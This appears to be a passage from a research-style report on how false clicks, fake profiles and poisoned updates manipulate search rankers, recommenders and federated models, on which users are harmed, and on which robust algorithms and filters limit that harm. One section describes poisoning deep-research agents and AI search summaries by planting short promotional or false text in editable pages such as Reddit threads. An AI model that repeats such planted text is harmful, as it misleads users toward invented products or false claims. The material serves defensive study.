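Far fewer people see the manipulated result on the rare query, though. If each person clicks once, the popular query has 2,000 times as many searchers. Overtaking the best page takes 58,001 false clicks on the popular query and 30 on the rare one, or about 0.6 per genuine searcher in both cases. Rare queries suit a manipulator who has few accounts or who wants to reach particular people, such as patients looking for a clinic that treats a rare disease.

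### Rankers that learn after every search

In online learning to rank, a system repeatedly shows a list of search results, observes the clicks and updates itself. Two recent simulations show how false signals in such systems can harm different people.

*Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) studies harm to people who arrive after the manipulation. The paper's ranker chose three of ten films to show in each of 500,000 rounds. Manipulators supplied all the feedback for the first 11,265 rounds, or 2.3% of the total, and then stopped. The ranker kept recommending their films in nearly all the remaining rounds. It had learned to rate the other films so low that it hardly ever showed them again, so honest users had little chance to correct it. A simpler attack with the same number of false signals did not do this lasting damage.

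According to their theory, the number of false signals needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Doubling the rounds to a million would raise the number of signals by only about 5%. But the attack depends on no honest user giving feedback during the opening rounds. That is unlikely on an established search engine, though it could happen on a new site or with a phrase nobody has searched for before.

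Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, looked at people who use a system at the same time. In their simulated network, each of 100 participants has a ranker that learns from its owner's clicks and exchanges updates with others. Twenty participants were malicious. They trained their rankers on false clicks, favouring irrelevant pages, and passed on the results. The table shows the average ranking score of honest participants after 30,000 searches on four standard datasets, where 1 is a perfect list:

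| Dataset | Malicious updates rejected | No updates exchanged | All updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEB30K | 0.415 | 0.326 | 0.089 |
| MQ2007 | 0.464 | 0.434 | 0.147 |
| Yahoo | 0.712 | 0.678 | 0.443 |
| Istella | 0.565 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Honest participants who accepted every update would have been much better off learning alone. The harm was spread almost evenly among them, with a standard deviation of 0.003 or less on each dataset. Because each participant's ranker applied one set of weights to every query, false clicks on some queries could worsen the results for other queries. The scores are averages over many test queries, so they don't show which queries were most affected.

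Once participants could defend themselves, newcomers had less protection because their search histories were shorter. Gregoriadis and colleagues had each ranker check incoming updates against its owner's past clicks. About 40 past searches were enough to reject a mildly harmful update, and ten were enough for a more harmful one. Against an attacker who knew the defence and the victim's history, even an improved version needed 80 to 150 searches. On a central search engine, the same number of manipulators would probably do less damage, because a malicious user can send only clicks and not whole model updates.

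### Data voids and the people who search in them

Rare and new queries often lack good pages as well as genuine clicks, which makes them easy targets for both kinds of search spam. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines data voids as search terms for which the available information is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Hardly anyone searched for it, and most of the results were pages that weather sites and directories generate automatically for every town. With a little effort, someone could have put a new page among the top results. Most people stop there, and on Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led to a second page.

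A void like this harms few people until they have a reason to search for the phrase. Manipulators can publish pages about an obscure phrase and then mention it on talk radio or in a Wikipedia article so that people look it up. Golebiewski and boyd cite Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. Roof wrote that after reading about a shooting in the news, he searched for "black on white crime" and first found a white supremacist site. Few other websites used that phrase. His account doesn't prove that the search changed his beliefs, but if it did, the people harmed most were his victims, who had never seen the results.

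Breaking news can draw many searchers to a void within hours. Few people looked up the Texas town of Sutherland Springs before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to link the town and the gunman to "Antifa", a name for militant anti-fascist activists. The claim reached the first page of search results. *Newsweek* then reported it under a headline that ended "According to Far-Right Media", but the results page cut off those words.

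Early searchers bore most of this harm, since reliable reporting usually fills such a void later. In the 100-click example, only 50 people searched, which limited how many could be harmed. Breaking news removes that limit because a new query can have a huge audience before the engine has collected any genuine clicks. Other voids develop slowly, such as those around outdated terms, which manipulators can fill over time, according to Data & Society, the research institute that published both reports by Golebiewski and boyd.

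The manipulators also got "Antifa" into the engines' automatic suggestions. The engines learn these suggestions from users' earlier searches, so people can manipulate them by deliberately searching for a false phrase. Sincere users can also skew results. When Golebiewski and boyd wrote their report, an image search for "CEO" returned mostly white men, and each click on those pictures could strengthen the pattern.

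Their evidence consists of individual cases. These suggest that people who follow the news and people who have just come across an unfamiliar phrase are at risk, but don't show how many such people there are or whether they differ from other users in age or education.

### How much spam researchers have measured

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common low-quality data voids are. The researchers collected 1.4 million different queries that people had shared on social media, often in posts telling others to search for something. They ran the queries on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and used a trained model to classify the results. Each time, between 0.44% and 1.16% of the queries, or roughly 6,000 to 16,000, led to low-quality data voids.

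Google had warned users about few of these. Its banner for unreliable results appeared on 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third, although the average quality of the websites barely changed. The banner was more common on queries with conspiracy-related words and less common where Google reported many matching pages. It never appeared when a query restricted the search to one website, even a notoriously unreliable one, so people sent to such a site by a ready-made query got no warning.

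These percentages count each query once, however many people typed it, so they don't show what share of searchers saw bad results. Robertson and colleagues also searched from only one location and mostly in English. Poor results are also not necessarily caused by manipulation.

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) studied 7,392 product searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". For about a year, they repeatedly collected the top 20 results from Google (through the privacy service Startpage), Bing and DuckDuckGo. Most of the results had affiliate links, which earn a website money when a reader follows them to a shop, although only a small share of product reviews on the web had them. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive text.

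Affiliate links don't make a page spam, since respected review sites use them too. Even the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a site was spam, a mass producer of thin reviews, or an ordinary magazine. Regulators and search engines can disagree as well. When the European Commission opened an investigation into one of Google's anti-spam policies, Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* called the investigation misguided and said the policy protects people from deceptive content.

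Bevendorff and colleagues found that Google's updates reduced spam, but only temporarily. Their conclusion, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, says that affiliate spam on Google had eased somewhat by the end of the year, while the quality of the text had declined on all three engines. They compared product searches with a research engine and a large collection of web pages, not with searches about health or news, so we can't say from their results that shoppers meet more spam than other searchers. We also can't compare their figures with those for data voids, because the two teams measured different things.

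### AI answers changed by planted comments

Many people now read an AI-written answer instead of a list of links. According to Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, most such services find web pages that match the question, add them to the model's prompt and ask the model to answer from them. A manipulator then only needs to get a page or comment into that material. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a real network that publishes articles for this purpose, notes that such networks can publish on platforms that AI search engines already trust, so they don't need to run their own websites.

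*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) is a draft study from Cornell Tech. After it attracted press coverage in 2026, moderators of a forum about medical supplements recognised that manipulators were already targeting them. Deep-research agents run many web searches and combine what they find into a report with citations. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open agents. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to one page that users can edit, such as a Reddit thread. This changed only what the agents saw, so nothing false appeared on the real web.

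The altered page turned up in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent, and 22% to 37% of all reports named the invented product or business. The abstract's figures of 38% to 51% cover only the runs in which the altered page turned up, according to the detailed results. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may react differently.

The risk varied greatly by topic. The table gives results for one agent, STORM. The second column counts the pages from user-written sites that came up for at least two questions on the topic.

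| Topic | Recurring user-written pages | Reports naming the invention, if the altered page turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling Comcast | 48 | 44% |
| Dating apps | 24 | 82% |
| Where to have brunch | 8 | 70% |
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 7 | 100% |
| Investing in cryptocurrency | 3 | 0% |
| Supplements for weight loss | 1 | Page never turned up |

The percentages are rough because each topic had few questions, but they show that the rarest topics are not always the most exposed. A single comment can affect many people if the agent keeps finding the same thread when they ask a common question in different words. Planted comments are unlikely to affect anyone when the agent mostly finds pages the public can't edit, such as those of health authorities.

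Even within one subject, the results depend on which questions are tested. After hearing from the moderators, Zhang and colleagues tested 460 questions adapted from forums about supplements, many about substances with little good evidence behind them. The altered text turned up for 21.5% of these questions, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist. An invented compound can go undetected for longer than an invented restaurant, because someone may buy a product sold under its name and take it for months.

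Exposure also depends on the service. User-written sites made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. The researchers didn't attack either product, because that would have required publishing false text on the real web.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (August 2026) reported that coordinated Reddit posts had led DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The report isn't based on a study, and it doesn't say how many people saw the summary or for how long.

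In the Cornell Tech tests, the answers changed because the model retrieved false text and repeated it, not because it learned from users. Its weights stayed the same. AdNews's account suggests the same was true of the DuckDuckGo summary. Once the text is gone from the website and the search index, new answers should no longer contain it, whereas a false claim planted through training can persist. An assessor can tell the two apart by asking the same question with the suspect page blocked. If the false answer disappears, the page caused it. If it remains, the assessor should look for other pages with the same claim before concluding that the model has learned it.

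### Sampling queries by rarity, language and stakes

An assessor who samples searches in proportion to traffic will see mostly popular queries. Suppose that popular queries make up 95% of searches and 0.5% of those searches return manipulated results, while rare queries make up 5% and the rate is 10%. The overall rate is:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.975%

Rare queries account for just over half of all exposures, but a proportional sample of 400 searches would include only about 20 of them, perhaps two with manipulated results. A better plan is to draw 200 searches from each group and weight the results by traffic, as in the calculation above. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5.25%, more than five times the true rate.

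The assessor should measure a query's rarity by how many genuine clicks the engine has collected for it, since a phrase that was unknown yesterday can have high traffic today. New phrases should be in their own group, and the assessor should check them within hours of a surge in searches. The sample should also include phrases that social media users tell others to look up. For AI answers, the assessor should ask each question in several wordings and count how often the same editable page appears.

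Each language needs its own list of queries, written by people who know what its speakers search for. Norocel and Lewandowski (2023), in *Google, data voids, and the dynamics of the politics of exclusion*, compiled queries about migration for Germany and Sweden to look for data voids. A translated English list would miss phrases that manipulators have coined in German or Swedish. Results can also differ by place, so the assessor should search from where the speakers live.

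High-stakes queries also need separate groups. Queries about medicines, investments, legal trouble, elections, urgent repairs and recovering a locked account need larger samples than their traffic would justify, because someone can lose their health or savings through one bad result, and total harm depends on the loss per exposure as well as the number of exposures.

The assessor also needs to repeat the searches because results change. Robertson and colleagues found that only about a third of the pages returned for a query were still returned five months later. Comparing the results with a baseline that leaves out the suspect clicks will show the effect of click manipulation, but not the effect of pages made to rank well. Someone also has to read the results to find those pages.

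## Choosing algorithms that limit an honest user's loss

Assessors usually measure the harm from manipulation after it happens. Some learning algorithms come with a mathematical proof, in advance, that this harm cannot exceed a certain limit, even if the manipulators know how the algorithm works.

Many of these proofs limit only the average loss across users, which can stay low while a few users lose a lot. An individual guarantee limits each user's loss separately, but it may cover only the total loss over all of that user's recommendations, so a single recommendation can still be badly wrong.

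### Why nearest-neighbour methods stay vulnerable

A nearest-neighbour recommender relies on the profiles most similar to a person's own, so fake profiles do damage by resembling that person. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2018), which presents research from about 2009, includes an example in which fake profiles never lose influence as the person rates more products, even though the extra ratings might be expected to make the differences clear.

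In the example, all honest users like odd-numbered products and dislike even-numbered ones. Each has rated only some of the pairs (products 1 and 2, products 3 and 4, and so on), and together their profiles cover every combination of rated and unrated pairs. Manipulators copy each honest profile and fill its blanks with the opposite ratings, so half of all profiles are fake.

Suppose Ana, an honest user, has rated products 1 to 10, and the recommender has to predict her opinion of product 11. Her nearest neighbours are the profiles that match all ten of her ratings and also rate product 11. A third of them are honest and like it. Another third are fake copies of those profiles and also like it. The rest are fake copies of profiles that left product 11 blank, with a dislike filled in. The recommender therefore predicts 2/3 instead of 1. If Ana had rated a hundred products, the three groups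 would still be the same size, and the error would be just as large.

Yan and Van Roy show that algorithms they call linear do better. A linear algorithm estimates how common each possible pattern of tastes is. When it learns from honest and fake profiles together, its estimates are a weighted average of those it would have made from each kind alone. As a person rates more products, the profiles that predicted those ratings badly lose weight.

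For example, suppose half of all profiles are fake. The honest profiles assign an 80% chance to each of Ana's ratings before she gives it, and the fake ones assign 50%. After five ratings, the fake profiles' weight in her predictions falls from 50% to 0.5⁵ ÷ (0.5⁵ + 0.8⁵), or about 9%.

This leads to a simple limit, where r is the share of profiles that are fake and n is the number of products the person has rated:

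average distortion ≤ (1 ÷ n) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − r))

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. If people give only yes-or-no ratings, the limit also caps the fall in the share of correct predictions, at √(ln(1 ÷ (1 − r)) ÷ 2n). The table gives this cap in percentage points:

| Products rated | 1% of profiles fake | 10% fake | 50% fake |
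|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 23.0 | 58.9 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 10.3 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 5.9 |

New users have the weakest protection. Yan and Van Roy calculate that a system that is normally right 80% of the time can stay right 75% of the time when 10% of its profiles are fake, if each new user rates at least 21 products before getting recommendations. The 75% figure is an average over all predictions from the user's first one onwards, so some later predictions could be worse.

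The limit holds even if manipulators cooperate and know every honest rating. Other algorithms are only "asymptotically linear", meaning they come to behave like linear ones as the data grow. One example is naive Bayes, which sorts users into types. The proof for these algorithms assumes manipulators draw their profiles at random from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover manipulators who tailor each profile to the honest data.

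Yan and Van Roy tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings of 500 films. They treated 4,000 users as honest, added fake profiles that promoted half of the films, and checked the predictions for another 1,000 users. With 10%, 30% or 50% fake profiles, the linear algorithm and naive Bayes stayed within the limit, while the nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded it. But for people with short histories, the fake profiles distorted naive Bayes's predictions more than the linear algorithm's.

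Robustness did not reduce accuracy in this test. Without manipulation, naive Bayes made the smallest errors for people with long histories, and the nearest-neighbour algorithm made the largest. However, none of the three algorithms was competitive with Netflix's own system.

### How a small group can lose despite the limit

The limit is an average over products and over the users the algorithm would expect from honest data. Yan and Van Roy say it gives no guarantee for any single product. It can also leave a small group almost unprotected.

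Suppose Ana belongs to the 1% of honest users who share an unusual taste, and everyone in this group dislikes a certain product. Manipulators control 10% of all profiles, and each fake profile copies the group's ratings but gives this product a high rating. The group's honest members make up 0.9% of all profiles, so once Ana has rated enough products to show her tastes, 10 ÷ 10.9, or about 92%, of the profiles that match hers are fake. A linear algorithm then gives a 92% chance that she likes the product, instead of the 0% it would have given without the fake profiles. Rating more products doesn't help her, because the fake profiles match her ratings of everything else.

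The average limit still holds, because the attack badly misleads only 1% of users about one product. One step in the proof does give a limit for each person. With 10% fake profiles, the probability the algorithm assigns to anyone's complete set of ratings can fall by at most 10%. But within that set, better predictions can offset worse ones. The fake profiles make Ana's unusual tastes look more common, so the algorithm predicts her other ratings better, which offsets most of the error about the promoted product.

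### Making raters earn their influence

The Influence Limiter protects each person separately. It tracks how much each rater has helped or harmed each recipient of recommendations (Resnick and Sami, 2008, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*). Suppose Ben's rating of a film raises Ana's predicted rating. If Ana later likes the film, Ben's rating has made the prediction more accurate, and he gains influence over her future recommendations. If she dislikes it, he loses influence.

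The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts that the system must withstand, and c, the total damage to one person's predictions that it will tolerate. The algorithm then weakens each rating as needed to enforce this rule:

most damage a rater can do on the next item = net benefit from that rater so far + c ÷ n

If c is 1 and n is 1,000, a new account can do at most 0.001 units of damage. Once Ben has improved Ana's predictions by 0.02 units, his next rating can do up to 0.021 units of damage. If he uses all of that influence to mislead her, his net damage is 0.001 units and he has no influence left. A manipulator with 1,000 accounts can therefore do Ana at most one unit of net damage, summed over all items. This holds even if nobody shares her tastes and most other accounts are fake.

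The guarantee has three gaps:

- It counts every unit of error equally. A manipulator could earn influence with good advice about cheap products and use it to promote one expensive fraud.
- It covers only the immediate effect of a rating. In many recommenders a rating also changes later predictions, and manipulators can often foresee how.
- The system can check a prediction only if the person rates the item. If false ratings hide a good film from Ana, she will probably never rate it. Resnick and Sami list this kind of selection bias as a problem for future research.

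### What honest newcomers lose

A new honest rater starts with as little influence as a new fake account, so the system at first ignores much of what that person knows. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n ÷ c). They also prove that any equally robust algorithm must lose about this much in the worst case.

Some fake accounts will build a good record by guessing at random. If 1,000 of them guess whether Ana will like each of ten films, about 31 will be right about the first five, and one will probably be right about all ten. The system therefore needs about ten correct ratings to tell a knowledgeable newcomer from the luckiest fake account, or about 20 if there are a million fake accounts. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, no record is long enough, and a robust system has to ignore everyone.

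This loss falls on the people who would have benefited from the newcomers' ratings. It is probably greatest for those who seldom rate anything, because other raters have few chances to earn influence over their recommendations. These people are safe from manipulation but get recommendations that reflect little of what other users know.

The Influence Limiter is also hard to apply to a chatbot that stores what it learns in shared weights, because the operator would have to work out how much each person's feedback changed each answer. It is easier to apply to shared memory, since an agent can record which entries it used and who wrote them.

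### Regret when most users are hostile

Resnick and Sami focus on the damage that false ratings do. Regret is a broader measure that also includes the loss from ignoring good information:

regret = total loss from the choices made − total loss from the best fixed choice in hindsight

Suppose Ana follows various film critics' recommendations over 100 evenings and is disappointed 40 times. If the best single critic would have disappointed her 25 times, her regret is 15. She could not have known at the start which critic to follow, so some regret is unavoidable.

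In *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, Christiano (2016) studies how users can reduce their regret by sharing experience when some of them lie. There are N users and M "experts", which can be any source of recommendations, such as different ranking formulas. In each round, one user follows an expert and then learns how well every expert's advice would have worked, on a scale from −1 to 1. The user posts these results for others to see, but a hostile user can post anything.

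A simple system would add up all the reports and favour the expert (a ranking formula, for example) with the best total, so many fake accounts could promote a bad one. Christiano's algorithm also learns which users each expert should advise. If fake accounts praise a formula that serves Ana badly, the formula gains weight overall, but the algorithm stops using it for Ana.

The guarantee applies to every group of honest users at once, and the operator doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It compares each group's results with those of the single expert that would have served the group best. Everyone outside the group may be hostile or may just have different tastes. If the group makes up a share α of all users and each user makes k decisions, then:

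average regret in the group ≤ about √(k × (log M ÷ group size + h ÷ α))

Here h = α log(1 ÷ α) + (1 − α) log(1 ÷ (1 − α)), and for a small group h ÷ α is roughly log(1 ÷ α) + 1. Someone who learned alone would have a limit of about √(k × log M).

The table applies these formulas to a million users who choose among 1,000 experts and make 10,000 decisions each. It sets the unknown constant factors to 1, so only the comparisons between figures are meaningful. The last column shows a term that Christiano's notation omits and that must be added to the main limit.

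| People who share the same best expert | Limit if they could identify one another | Main limit on average regret | Further term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.4 | 118 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 | 237 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 281 | 177 |
| 100 | 26 | 321 | 1,771 |
| Nobody else (learning alone) | – | 263 | – |

Hostile users do little damage to a large group of honest users with similar tastes. If 10,000 such users share a system with 10,000 hostile ones, the main limit on the honest users' loss is 118. Adding another 980,000 hostile users raises it only to 237. Christiano means this when he says that additional users never significantly degrade performance.

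The guarantee is much weaker for someone with rare tastes, who has only 99 similar users. The main limit is already higher than for learning alone, because the algorithm has to find the few useful reports among those of a million users. The further term makes the limit almost meaningless. It depends on the total number of decisions that all users make and is divided among the group, so each member of a small group gets a large share. In this example, it matters most for groups of fewer than about 1,000, the square root of the number of users. These are worst-case limits, and the algorithm may do better in practice.

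One remedy, which Christiano does not analyse, would be to run a private learner for each user alongside the shared one and gradually favour whichever has served that user better. By the standard theory of such algorithms, this would add regret on the order of √k, or about 100 in this example. Each user would then be guaranteed to do not much worse than with their private learner alone.

The algorithm also needs more feedback than most services get. A person who watches one recommended film doesn't find out how the other 999 experts' suggestions would have turned out. The algorithm stores a separate weight for each pair of user and expert, or at least a billion weights in this example.

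### Deciding whom and what to trust

An earlier algorithm, from *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014), needs less feedback but sets a weaker limit on an honest user's loss. People learn only how their own interactions turned out. The system considers one proposed interaction at a time, such as buying from a merchant or watching a film, and decides whether it should go ahead, rather than choosing the best of several options.

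The paper compares an honest group's results with what its members would have achieved by interacting only with one another. In the case of films, the "group" also includes the films that suit its members. If ρ is the largest gain or loss from one interaction and T is the total number of interactions, then:

group's regret ≤ a constant × ρ × ∛(N × T²)

This also holds for every honest group at once, however the other users behave. Per person, it comes to about ρ × k^(2/3) ÷ α, where k is now the average number of interactions per user. If half of all users belong to the group, the average regret per interaction falls to a tenth of ρ after about 8,000 interactions each. If the group has a tenth of the users, this takes a million interactions each, and if it has a hundredth, a billion. (These figures again set the constant to 1.)

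The guarantee would therefore never become useful to someone with few similar users. Christiano estimates that in the paper's main example, where users do one another favours, each user might need tens of thousands of interactions, and describes the method as "far from practical". Part of the problem is unavoidable, because Christiano proves that for any method there are cases in which honest users together lose at least an amount proportional to ρ × √k for each hostile user.

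A manipulator who can create accounts freely can still do a lot of harm. Christiano suggests charging new users a deposit and refunding it if their interactions go well. This would discourage fake accounts, but could also deter honest people who can't afford the deposit.

### When manipulators react to each update

In continual learning, a manipulator can watch how the system changes after each update and adjust the next false signal to match. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate limits, called certificates, for this situation. They assume that each signal has the same small chance of coming from a manipulator, who can see the model's entire history.

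Their proof assigns each possible state of the model a number for how much future damage that state makes possible. It then puts an upper limit on the current loss plus the expected change in this number during one update. Over many updates the changes cancel out, so the average loss can't exceed that limit, whatever the manipulator does.

An operator can limit how far one false rating moves an estimate by making the system learn more slowly. Suppose a system estimates a product's average rating by moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new rating. Honest ratings average 3, and 5% of all ratings are a false 5. In the long run, the estimate averages 3.1 whatever the fraction. But one false rating can move the estimate from 3 to 4 if the fraction is a half, and only to 3.02 if it is a hundredth. The smaller fraction also slows recovery. Once the manipulators stop, the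 error takes about 69 honest ratings to halve, compared with one for the larger fraction.

Bose and colleagues use certificates to choose settings that balance robustness against ordinary accuracy. They tested the approach on image classifiers with 1% to 5% false data, and the attacks they tried always did less damage than the certified limit. They also applied it to a simple model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers, and found that poor settings made this model much more vulnerable. The certificates cover only linear models, so they can't yet show how much damage false feedback could do to the chatbot itself.

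A certificate limits the average loss over time and across a chosen population, which in the image tests was the whole population. The theory also allows an operator to calculate a separate certificate from one group's data, which would show whether a minority has a high limit despite a low overall one. An individual could still lose more than the group's average.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask whether a system can eventually recover completely, so that its extra error shrinks to zero. They study methods that learn from successive batches of data and penalise large changes to the model. The answer depends on the manipulation:

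| Manipulation | Can the method guarantee recovery? |
|---|---|
| A constant share of batches, pushed in a consistent direction | No |
| A constant share of batches, with unlimited random noise | No |
| A constant share of batches, with limited random noise | Yes |
| A fixed number of batches, however long the system runs | Yes, if it checks each update against the previous one |

A persistent campaign to promote a product falls in the first row because it pushes the system in a consistent direction. Recovery can't be guaranteed in that case because the false data can look exactly like a real change in what users want. This is consistent with the certificates, which limit the damage but don't eliminate it.

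### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Main assumption | Who is protected | Cost when everyone is honest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear recommenders (Yan and Van Roy) | Known limit on the share of fake profiles | Users on average, across many products | None from the guarantee itself | Test on Netflix ratings |
| Influence Limiter (Resnick and Sami) | Known limit on the number of fake accounts | Each person, across all items | Loses some of what new raters know | Proofs |
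| Shared expert advice (Christiano, 2016) | Users learn how every expert's advice would have worked | Large groups with similar tastes, on average | Little if tastes are similar, more if they differ | Proofs |
| Filtering interactions (Christiano, 2014) | Verified identities and one interaction at a time | Large honest groups, on average | Many interactions before the system works well | Proofs |
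| Certificates (Bose and colleagues) | Linear model and a known share of false signals | A chosen population, on average over time | Often slower or more restricted learning | Tests on images and ratings of chatbot answers |

None of these papers reports a company using its method in a live service. The Influence Limiter offers the strongest protection to a person with unusual tastes, but it works best where people rate often. A music service might get enough ratings from each listener, but a mattress shop whose customers buy once every ten years would not. The shop could treat customers who receive identical recommendations as one recipient, which Resnick and Sami allow, but the guarantee would then cover the group instead of each customer.

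Most of these guarantees also depend on a number the operator has to guess, such as the share of false signals. If the operator assumes 1% and the true figure is 10%, the limit for a linear recommender is about three times too low. Operators should therefore calculate the limit for several values of that share. They should also simulate an attack in which every fake profile imitates one small group, because a system can stay within its limit on average while that group receives almost entirely false predictions about a product.

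## Removing manipulated input without harming honest users

An operator that finds manipulation in a running system usually responds by detecting the false signals, quarantining them, removing them, repairing the system, and checking again how each group of users is faring. Honest users can be harmed at every step, whether the operator acts or waits.

### Who a filter flags by mistake

When an operator is quicker to flag accounts, fewer people meet the manipulated output, but it wrongly accuses more honest people whose behaviour looks suspicious. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's 100,000 accounts are fake, and a filter catches 900 of them but also flags 2% of the honest accounts, or 1,980. Despite the low error rate, 69% of the 2,880 flagged accounts are honest, because honest accounts outnumber fakes by 99 to 1. If a tenth of all accounts were fake, only 17% of the flagged accounts would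 be honest at the same error rates.

The share of honest users that a filter wrongly flags is its false-positive rate. An overall rate of 2% can conceal large differences between groups:

| Accounts | Number | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Honest, with unusual behaviour | 9,900 | 1,089 | 11% |
| Other honest accounts | 89,100 | 891 | 1% |

The unusual tenth of honest users makes up 55% of the honest users the filter wrongly flags. If the operator ignores everyone the filter flags, a recommender loses 11% of the data it could learn from this group. Members who were never flagged may then get worse recommendations too, because the system has less data on the tastes they share.

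A system that learns continually from users also has to keep filtering their input. If the filter ran monthly and its errors were independent from month to month, it would flag 75% of the unusual group at least once in a year, compared with 11% of other honest users. In practice, it would probably flag many of the same people each time, so fewer people would be harmed, but for longer.

### Measured errors by type of user

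Researchers don't appear to have published false-positive rates by type of user for review filters or detectors of fake recommender profiles. In *Are Your Reviewers Being Treated Equally?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that spam detectors put new reviewers at greater risk of a false accusation, while established reviewers can hide a little spam among many ordinary reviews. But they measure fairness by how well the detector ranks spam above genuine reviews in each group, which doesn't show how many honest newcomers it flags. In the nearest evidence, Singhal and colleagues found that Yelp was less likely to recommend newcomers' reviews, but they had no certain record of which reviews were honest.

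*Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) tested three detectors of fake profiles and reported only how well they found the fakes. It explains that overall accuracy means little when fakes are rare. With five fakes among 100 users, a detector that labels every user genuine is 95% accurate. This is a good reason to omit overall accuracy, but not to omit how many honest users the detectors flagged.

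Better measurements exist for federated learning, in which participants' devices send updates to a shared model. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how often filters rejected updates from the 20% of honest participants for whom the current model performed worst. Some federated systems enlarge these participants' updates so that the model improves for them. A filter that rejects unusually large updates therefore tends to reject updates from the people the enlargement is meant to help.

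Each round included ten honest participants and four malicious ones. The table compares H-nobs, which filters updates mainly by size, with the new method, FUSE. FUSE also checks whether an update looks like a plausible mixture of the categories in a small set of trusted examples. The figures are averages over seven kinds of attack.

| Data | Worst-served honest updates rejected, H-nobs | Same, FUSE | Malicious updates rejected, H-nobs | Same, FUSE |
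|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 35% | 0.2% | 63% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | 36% | 1.7% | 61% | 96% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 24% | 0% | 66% | 99.8% |
| News articles | 22% | 9.7% | 69% | 86% |

On the handwritten digits, H-nobs rejected 92% of the worst-served participants' updates under the attack it handled worst. A third method, BOBA, rejected at most 6% of these participants' updates on average but caught only 14% to 37% of malicious updates.

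On news articles, FUSE removed an average of 9.7% of the worst-served participants' updates across seven attacks. In six of them, it removed every malicious update and none from these participants. In the seventh, it missed every malicious update and removed 68% of these participants' updates. FUSE removes four updates per round, so each time it misses a malicious update, it removes an honest one instead. The seventh attack reduced accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, so the filter may have hurt these participants more than the attackers did.

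A filter can also do harm after the manipulators have left. In a test on the handwritten digits, Sun and colleagues reduced the number of malicious updates per round from four to none but kept removing four updates. The share of honest participants' weighted influence that survived the filter fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case. The model remained about as accurate overall, so an operator that watched only accuracy would see no reason to relax the filter.

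FUSE's guarantees assume that participants differ only in how many examples of each category they have. They don't cover someone whose examples of a category look different from everyone else's, such as a person with very unusual handwriting. An attacker who imitated plausible mixtures of categories also got past the filter, reducing accuracy on photographs from 82.4% to 65.6%.

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) used data with real divisions between hospitals: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions, and skin lesion images from six centres. Malkani tested rules that limit the influence of unusual updates, such as taking the median of the hospitals' proposed changes to each of the model's weights.

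Several of these rules gave less influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. As in the experiments on small groups, size alone didn't determine who lost out. In the heart data, the most unusual updates came from the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 patients in the training data, and the median rule cut its influence to 49% of an equal share. In the skin data, they came from the largest centre, whose influence the same rule cut to 48%. A related rule raised the model's accuracy on the smallest skin centre's patients from 76.6% to 91.3%.

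The median rule sometimes made an attack worse for the people harmed most. During one subtle attack on the heart data, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 0.3 points when the server averaged all the updates, and by 9.5 points under the median rule.

Giving larger hospitals more weight caused another problem. One skin centre held 53.4% of the training images, so a median weighted by data always equalled that centre's value, regardless of the other five. Even with no attack, accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average. An operator that weights users by activity runs a similar risk if a few accounts supply most of the signals.

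### Quarantine before removal

In a quarantine, the system stops learning from a suspicious account but keeps the account's data and continues to serve its owner. This stops the damage from growing while someone investigates, and the operator can reverse the quarantine. Honest users in quarantine are still harmed, because the system no longer adapts to them.

Malkani measured a comparable loss by leaving out one hospital's data and testing the shared model on that hospital's patients. Across all the hospitals and rules tested, the largest drops in accuracy were 34 points in the heart data and 42 points in the skin data. Hospitals differ from one another far more than most users of a film site do. A hospital could also train its own model instead of using one that had learned nothing from its patients.

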